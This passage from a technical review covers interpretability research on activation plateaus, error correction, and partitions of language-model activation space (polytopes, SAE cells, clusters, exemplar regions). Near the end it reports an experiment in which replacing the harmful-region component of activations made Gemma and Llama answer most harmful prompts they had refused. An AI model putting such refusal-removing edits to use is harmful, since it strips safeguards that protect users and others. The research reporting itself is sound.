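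Over many layers these errors can grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that shrink them. They prove that the resulting network, with width d, can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network 1,000 neurons wide could therefore handle about 32,000 features at each step. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives another construction that prevents the errors from accumulating at any depth. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are binary and that few are present at once.

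Two ReLU neurons are enough to show how correction creates a plateau. Let x be the reading for one feature, which should be 0 or 1, and apply

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

three times:

| Reading | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

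Each layer doubles the distance from 0.5 until the reading reaches 0 or 1. The final output is 0 until x = 0.4375, then climbs steeply, and is 1 from x = 0.5625 onwards. A random perturbation of a real activation spreads a little noise over many features, and layers like these would remove it. A perturbation concentrated on one feature would cross the threshold at a smaller size.

In the same example, the six neurons divide the line into seven polytopes, three on each plateau and one on the climb between them. Each plateau is a group of neighbouring polytopes with the same constant map. Error correction and polytope groups are therefore compatible explanations here, because the layers use these groups to correct errors.

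Similar maps aren't enough to make a plateau, though. Polytopes that all had the same steep map would give a straight diagonal. On a plateau, the maps' output must also be nearly constant along the path, and the general argument for polytopes doesn't determine where this should happen.

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, doubted that the GPT-2 results supported the theory. He argued that any model that behaves correctly has to tolerate small variations in its input, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that this doesn't explain how the model tolerates them, and that some mechanism must absorb the perturbation, even if it is only neurons whose thresholds are hard to reach. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus "weak evidence" for error correction.

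### Where plateaus form

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the mechanism behind the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The curves sharpened gradually from layer to layer, as in the table above. When the researchers replaced each MLP's output with its average over the whole path, so that the outputs no longer varied with α, the plateaus disappeared. Doing the same to attention had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves, so normalisation isn't necessary for the plateaus, although that version was originally trained with LayerNorm.

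This is encouraging for the polytope framework, because MLPs are the part of a transformer it describes best. Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested the link between plateaus and polytopes directly by measuring the polytope density of each MLP at every step. They counted a neuron as on when its GELU output was positive. The density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, and they saw no such rise for a pair of prompts without a plateau.

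This fits the prediction that boundaries gather where the output changes, but Shinkle and Heimersheim show it only on example prompts, not on a large sample. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians, a simple measure of sensitivity, also spiked clearly in the same place, so it seems to locate the change at least as well as counting boundaries does.

### Do features leave the plateau first?

If a network performs error correction, it should respond more readily to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over two. Polytopes alone do not imply this difference. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for it by measuring how far they could rotate an activation before its plateau ended.

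Suppose the plateau ends at distance a along one direction and b along another. For a mixture with components x and y, they fit the curve

(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

If p = 2, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse, and mixing the directions makes no difference. If p is larger, the edge is closer to a rectangle, and a perturbation that mixes the directions must be larger to reach it. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the distance to the edge is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the distance along either direction alone.

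They took candidate features from three sources. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that change later layers the most. The third set comes from a sparse autoencoder. The exponents below are medians for Gemma-2-9B, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

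| Directions | p | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The contrastive result held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the directions rotated away from the candidates. The controls make this the best evidence so far that plateaus are related to features. Differences between random activations are an especially good control because they match contrastive directions in everything except having a shared concept. Gemma-2-9B also has plateaus, so the 2024 exception doesn't apply to every Gemma model.

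However, the effect is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidate features weaken it, and they found exponents of 3 to 3.4 in a toy model with known features. Even at 3.4, an equal mixture of two features needs only 15% more distance than a single feature. In preliminary work, they also found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They acknowledge that plateaus might come from general learned robustness, or from a mechanism that returns stray activations to the curved surface where real ones lie.

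The polytope framework is compatible with any of these exponents, because enough small flat-sided pieces can approximate an edge of any shape. It therefore would not have predicted the bulge, although it can describe the bulge once someone has measured it.

### Basins in newer models

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B around circles centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of a later layer moved. A stretch of the circle where the output moves slowly is a basin, since the layers push nearby activations closer together there.

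Two real activations usually lay in separate basins with a barrier of rapid change between them, while two artificial activations with matching statistics generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model.

The speed at a single activation did not distinguish real activations from artificial ones, because the artificial ones lay in basins too. This conflicts with Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that matched random vectors in GPT-2 have no plateau. However, the experiments used different models and different numbers of layers. The GPT-2 test ran through nearly all the layers, while Finlayson and colleagues often used only a few in the middle, and plateaus sharpen with every layer.

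They also found basins with recognisable content. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin, and the English basin was the largest. When they moved the first activation of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals, the model refused to answer.

Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test using the language basins. Adding a fixed vector to activations from English text can make Llama 3.1 8B continue in Chinese, but the best strength varies from token to token. They chose the strength that put each activation at the point in the neighbouring basin where the output changed most slowly. On web text unlike the Wikipedia articles used for tuning, 6.6% of output tokens were then not Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the ideal strength for every token would have given 3.9%. The gain is modest,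 but it shows that the position of a basin helps predict what the model will write. They found that position by measuring only how fast the output changed, without recording which neurons were on.

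## Methods that read concepts from partitions of activation space

Several recent methods divide a language model's activation space into regions and give each region a meaning, such as the next word or the topic of the text. Some use boundaries fixed by the model's own weights. Others use the boundaries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train separately on the model's activations. Clustering methods draw boundaries around the activations that a particular body of text produces.

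The boundaries drawn by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a clustering algorithm move when researchers retrain the SAE or cluster different text, even though the model hasn't changed. A good benchmark score for clusters is therefore not evidence that the model's own polytopes are meaningful, nor does a theorem about those polytopes support the clusters.

### The output layer as a power diagram

The simplest partition in a language model comes at the very end. The unembedding gives each token j in the vocabulary a score, or logit, of W_j·z + b_j. Here z is the final vector, W_j is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and b_j is its bias, which is zero in most current models. The vectors z for which token j has the highest logit form a cell. Ma and Wolfinger show that these cells form a power diagram with centres and weights

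c_j = W_j/2,  ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4

To check this, expand the quantity that a power diagram minimises:

‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j = ‖z‖² − W_j·z + ‖W_j‖²/4 − ν_j = ‖z‖² − (W_j·z + b_j)

Since ‖z‖² is the same for every token, the smallest value belongs to the token with the highest logit. The diagram is exact, but it is only another way of writing the rule that picks the token with the highest logit. Every linear classifier, even an untrained one, has such a diagram. With zero biases, each cell is a cone, as in the diagram for attention keys, so the top token depends only on the direction of z.

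Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category, such as "pet", as a union of cells. They also try to read hierarchies from the centres and weights. In their terms, token j dominates token j′ if

ν_j − ν_j′ − ‖c_j − c_j′‖² > 0

They state as a theorem that cell j then contains cell j′. This can't be right, because each z has only one highest-scoring token (apart from ties), so the cells never overlap. Their proof shows that j outscores j′ at one point, the centre c_j′, and then wrongly extends this to the whole cell.

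With zero biases, the condition reduces to

W_j·W_j′ > ‖W_j′‖²

For example, let "animal" have the row (2, 1) and "dog" the row (1, 0). Their dot product is 2 and the squared length of "dog" is 1, so "animal" dominates "dog". But at z = (0, −1), "dog" scores 0 and "animal" scores −1, so part of the cell for "dog" lies outside the cell for "animal".

The cells don't determine domination. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits equally, so no boundary moves. Adding (−2, 0), for example, changes "animal" to (0, 1) and "dog" to (−1, 0). Their dot product is now 0, so "animal" no longer dominates "dog".

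The score could still be a useful heuristic, since it is high when two rows point in similar directions and the second is short. Ma and Wolfinger tested it on category names and their known members, such as "animal" and "dog", from the WordNet database. They counted a member as found if its score beat the average for random tokens. In Phi-2, accuracy ranged from 0.59 for cognition to 0.88 for plants. In Pythia-70M, it exceeded 0.90 for animals and plants but was 0.45 for cognition, below the random baseline of 0.54. This was the one failure among the eight main cases, and an appendix reports another, for animals in Gemma-2-2B (0.57 against a baseline of 0.58). The test also compares members only with random tokens, so it doesn't show whether the score distinguishes a member like "dog" from a related word like "veterinarian".

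### The Geometric Lens

Ma and Wolfinger also want to label the regions inside the model. They do this with a lens, a method that translates a vector from a middle layer into tokens. An older method, the Logit Lens, applies the unembedding directly to the vector. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a different prompt and reads what the model predicts next. The Geometric Lens uses the model's own remaining layers:

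1. Record the residual stream vector at one position and layer.
2. In every later layer, make that position attend only to itself.
3. Run those layers and read the token with the highest logit.

If the model met the conditions of the single-token theorem, the remaining layers would be piecewise linear. Ma and Wolfinger treat the resulting token as the label of the linear region that contains the vector. But the top token can change within a linear region, just as a classifier's top class can change inside a polytope. Cutting each region wherever the top token changes would give every piece a single label, but only by construction.

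The lens runs the model as usual, but with part of the attention removed. This doesn't require linear regions, and it works on models that have no exact ones because they use smooth activations and normalisation layers. Its results are therefore evidence about what the later layers do with a vector, not about polytopes.

Ma and Wolfinger tested it on prompts with misleading context, such as "You are in a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped their names", followed by a sentence asking which city the Louvre is in. The right answer is still Paris, but the models usually named one of the two misleading cities. The table shows how often each lens gave the right city at layer 20 for prompts about Paris, London and Berlin, in that order.

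| Model | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.07, 0.52, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.39, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.61, 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32, 0.01, 0.24 | 0.41, 0.03, 0.29 | 0.41, 0.06, 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.28, 0.36 |

Each city has 100 prompts, so the Geometric Lens beats Patchscopes by one prompt for Paris in Phi-2 and by six for London. Both differences could easily be chance, but the lead for Berlin is too large to be chance. Ma and Wolfinger report that their lens wins in every case, but it ties with Patchscopes for Paris in Gemma-2-9B. It leads Patchscopes by more than ten points in eight of the twelve comparisons.

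The choice of layer favours the Geometric Lens, however. Ma and Wolfinger picked layer 20 because the lens had tended to give factually correct tokens around there on ordinary prompts. That layer is about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B but less than halfway through Gemma-2-9B. A fairer test would use separate prompts to choose the best layer for each lens, and would vary the Patchscopes prompt, which Ma and Wolfinger left at its default.

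In every prompt, the right answer is also the capital of the country whose cities the prompt mentions. A lens that produced "Paris" after any mention of French cities would score well without detecting anything about the Louvre. Prompts about landmarks in Nice or Bordeaux would distinguish the two explanations.

If the effect is real, it may occur because the lens removes attention, which would stop the later layers from copying the misleading name from the context. One could check by blocking attention to only the misleading names and seeing whether the model itself then answers "Paris". Ma and Wolfinger say they have not yet tried any causal interventions.

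### Toxic text and the signs of gates

An earlier paper, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023), used a model's own boundaries to summarise each MLP layer in seven numbers rather than to label individual regions. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, over the text, of the share of gates with a positive sign at each token. The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distance from each token's vector to the nearest gate boundary. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so each text gets 224 numbers.

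These models use SwiGLU, so the piecewise-affine formula is not exact for them, although the paper describes it as exact. The signs and distances are still well defined.

A linear classifier using the 224 numbers detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.821 for the best of six existing toxicity detectors. Using only the numbers from the first three layers gave an AUC of 0.947 and took about five milliseconds per text. The toxic examples were Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw competition and documents from the Pile into which the researchers had inserted a toxic sentence.

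The score depends heavily on what counts as non-toxic text. The main text lists clean Jigsaw comments among the non-toxic examples, but according to an appendix, the toxicity evaluations omitted them. The appendix reports an AUC of 0.898 with those comments included. Without them, a classifier could do well just by recognising Wikipedia comments. In another test, these features distinguished clean Jigsaw comments from six other kinds of text with an AUC of 0.993.

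The existing detectors were also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them on this mixture of texts. A useful control for the altered documents would be to insert a harmless sentence, since any interruption might change the seven numbers.

Other internal features have the same weakness. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. Accuracy varied widely across datasets, and classifiers that used SAE features also relied on quirks of particular datasets.

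Some later work on toxicity returned to using directions in activation space. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) detects toxicity with linear classifiers on a model's hidden states, and *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reduces it in Gemma by steering with SAE features. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, steering with the best single feature from an SAE with about 65,000 features left toxicity scores 0.062 higher than steering with the best one from an SAE with about 16,000. The larger SAE had split toxicity across several features, and steering with their sum reduced the gap to 0.01.

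### A sparse autoencoder has cells of its own

An SAE computes a code from an activation x and then rebuilds x from the code:

code = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc),  rebuilt x = W_dec code + b_dec

The function ρ sets most entries to zero. In a ReLU SAE it zeroes the negative entries, and in a TopK SAE it zeroes all but the K largest. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, point out that ρ leaves the remaining entries unchanged. Once we know which entries remain, the whole calculation is affine. Each set of active entries therefore defines a convex cell with one affine map, just as a spline code does in a ReLU network.

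For a TopK SAE, the cells form a K-th order power diagram, which groups points by their K closest centres instead of the single closest one, again after adjusting for the weights. It is also an ordinary power diagram with one centre for each set of K entries, located at the average of their encoder vectors. The proof resembles the one for a ReLU layer. The K entries with the largest scores are the set of K entries with the largest average score, and that average is an affine function of x.

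Even a small dictionary can have a huge number of cells. With 4,096 entries and K = 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ possible sets of active entries, though many may never occur. The cells can't be arranged freely, however, because all their centres are averages of the same 4,096 vectors. In an example from Budd and colleagues, four entries with K = 2 give six possible sets, whose centres can never be the corners of a regular hexagon.

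Budd and colleagues then compare SAEs with simpler codes. K-means replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. A more accurate code also records where the activation lies within the cluster, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the cluster varies most. They prove that the best unrestricted piecewise-affine code uses the cluster mean plus a local PCA correction in every cell. On 100 points in the plane from three clusters, a TopK SAE reconstructed them more accurately than k-means but less accurately than k-means with one PCA direction per cluster.

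The unrestricted code is more accurate because it can choose new directions in every cell, but its coordinates mean different things in different cells. The first coordinate might represent the size of a dog in one cell and the tense of a verb in another. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use the same dictionary everywhere.

This bears on the decomposition problem from the debate over the polytope lens. A code with separate directions for each cell would need one "sunny" direction for ducks and another for beaches. An SAE can use the same "sunny" entry for both, so a new combination of known entries doesn't need a new explanation. But this advantage comes from interpreting the entries, which are directions, rather than the cells. It also depends on "sunny" having the same direction wherever it appears.

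Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make a similar distinction. An SAE cell can be too narrow to match a concept, because it fixes the state of every entry. The region where a single entry is active can be too broad, because it joins many cells. In a ReLU SAE this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. They therefore study the overlap of several such regions. In one artificial dataset, where other concepts surrounded the target concept, a single ReLU entry matched it with an F1 score of 0.405 and seven together scored 0.887. (F1 combines the share of the concept found with the share of the selected points that belong to it.)

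The results were less tidy for language models. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective entry that was active on 70% of its tokens. The entry's region closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. One entry for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a "b" near the start of a token. Such an entry may look correct in a list of examples even though its boundary doesn't match the human concept.

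The shape of an SAE's cells also depends on its design. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), ReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle. Budd and colleagues also cite an experiment in which SAEs found features in transformers with random weights, and automated tests rated these features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Finding interpretable features is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the corresponding concepts, and it is even weaker evidence about the model's own polytopes.

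### Regions with their own local directions

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea close to k-means plus local PCA. It models activations as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, each with a centre and ten local directions of variation. An activation belongs mainly to the cluster most likely to have generated it. Because the clusters have different shapes, the boundaries between them are generally curved, unlike the flat faces of polytopes.

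Up to 32,000 clusters were fitted to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One cluster in Llama covered film and book genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television and crime. Another covered the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and political bodies.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts treating concepts as directions with treating them as points. A sparse autoencoder adds up directions, so its reconstructions can extend outwards without limit. Codes based on points reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of those points, so the reconstruction stays inside their convex hull. Shafran and colleagues combine the two by using centres as points and adding local directions to them.

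Their main benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls a particular answer. Researchers change the selected part and check whether the model's answer changes as intended. Three of the four tasks concern facts about places, and the fourth concerns the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| What the part controls | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, clusters | Llama, SAE | Llama, clusters |
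|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Position of the answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The clusters outperform SAEs in every comparison, but Shafran and colleagues fitted the clusters to the benchmark's training examples, whereas the SAE scores come from large general-purpose dictionaries. Ordinary PCA scored 74.3% on the multiple-choice task in Llama, better than both. A fairer comparison would fit all the methods to the same activations.

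In an additional test in Gemma, using only the regions' centres left accuracy almost unchanged on the three place tasks but lowered it from 80% to 39% on the multiple-choice task. The region alone was enough to change the model's answer about a continent, but changing the position of an answer also required the directions inside the region.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of a cluster-based reconstruction was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. These percentages are shares of vector length that judges found interpretable, based on 50 activations per method. They are not directly comparable, because a cluster-based reconstruction has only two parts, and the centre probably accounts for much of the length, since activations in the residual stream share a large common component. The judging also differed. Students assessed whether an activation's neighbours within the cluster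 shared a theme, while a language model compared descriptions of SAE entries with the text.

In steering tests on Gemma, moving activations towards a cluster centre had roughly twice the median score of steering with SAE features. In Llama, the gain was about a third in only one of the two layers tested. Telling the model which subject to discuss worked better than either method.

Concepts often spread over several clusters. "Happiness" and "surprise", for example, had separate clusters within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Of 670 clusters, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Shafran and colleagues give no comparison figure for randomly chosen clusters, so it is unclear how many of these shared themes could be due to a lenient judge.

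### Regions around examples

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a method that needs less compute. It subtracts a typical activation from each activation, rescales the result to length 1, and processes the results one at a time. An activation joins the region of a stored example if it is close enough to that example, and otherwise becomes a new example. Each region consists of the activations that are closer in angle to its example than to any other. The boundaries between regions are flat, but they depend on the examples rather than on the model's gates.

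Building such a dictionary takes about a thousandth as many tokens as training a comparable SAE. The main drawback is that the regions depend on the order of the text. Rumbelow repeated the process with the text in five different orders and matched the regions across runs. The average cosine similarity between matched regions was about 0.8 for the 20% predicted to be most stable and about 0.6 for the 20% predicted to be least stable.

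On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting 500 concepts in text, the best version reached an average AUC of 0.937. The best SAE method scored 0.911, even though the concepts come from descriptions of SAE features. Classifiers trained on labelled activations scored 0.946. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, so most of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary.

This benchmark also provides little evidence about region boundaries. Rumbelow scored each text by its highest cosine similarity to a region's average activation, without checking whether any token fell inside the region. The region therefore served only to find a useful direction. Comparing texts with the stored examples instead of the averages reduced the score from 0.937 to 0.832.

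In another test, which does use region membership, Rumbelow recorded what share of a text's tokens fell into each region and trained linear classifiers on those shares to identify the text's topic or sentiment. With 20,295 regions, these classifiers reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations, and with 203 regions they reached 82%. Region membership therefore preserves much of the information needed for these tasks.

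The most informative experiment compares models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Rumbelow grouped activations from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. Before tuning, at most 23% of the harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B fell into regions containing only harmful prompts, and at most 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. After tuning, these figures rose to 99% and 100% in the best layers. Clustering the prompts by their words, with the same number of clusters, placed 27% of the harmful prompts in clusters containing only harmful prompts. Tuning therefore reorganised the activations, and differences in wording alone don't explain the result.

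Rumbelow then replaced the harmful regions' component of each activation with the corresponding component from harmless regions. Before this change, both models had refused all 32 harmful prompts. With the change at layer 14, Gemma answered 88% of them and Llama answered 91%. At the layers where the regions separated the prompts best, Gemma answered only 22% and Llama 16%. How cleanly regions separate two kinds of prompt therefore doesn't predict where changing them will alter behaviour.

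Rumbelow also explains why smaller regions don't solve the decomposition problem. Suppose a word's activation depends strongly on its colour, less on its language and least on its grammatical role. Large regions separate the colours, smaller ones also separate the languages, and the smallest also separate the roles. The regions multiply as clusters of polytopes do, so ten colours, five languages and eight roles make 400. No region represents French alone, because French is spread over 80 of them, and the partition doesn't show which ones belong together. Rumbelow suggests subtracting neighbouring regions to find how they differ, which would give a direction for each pair, but hasn't tried it.
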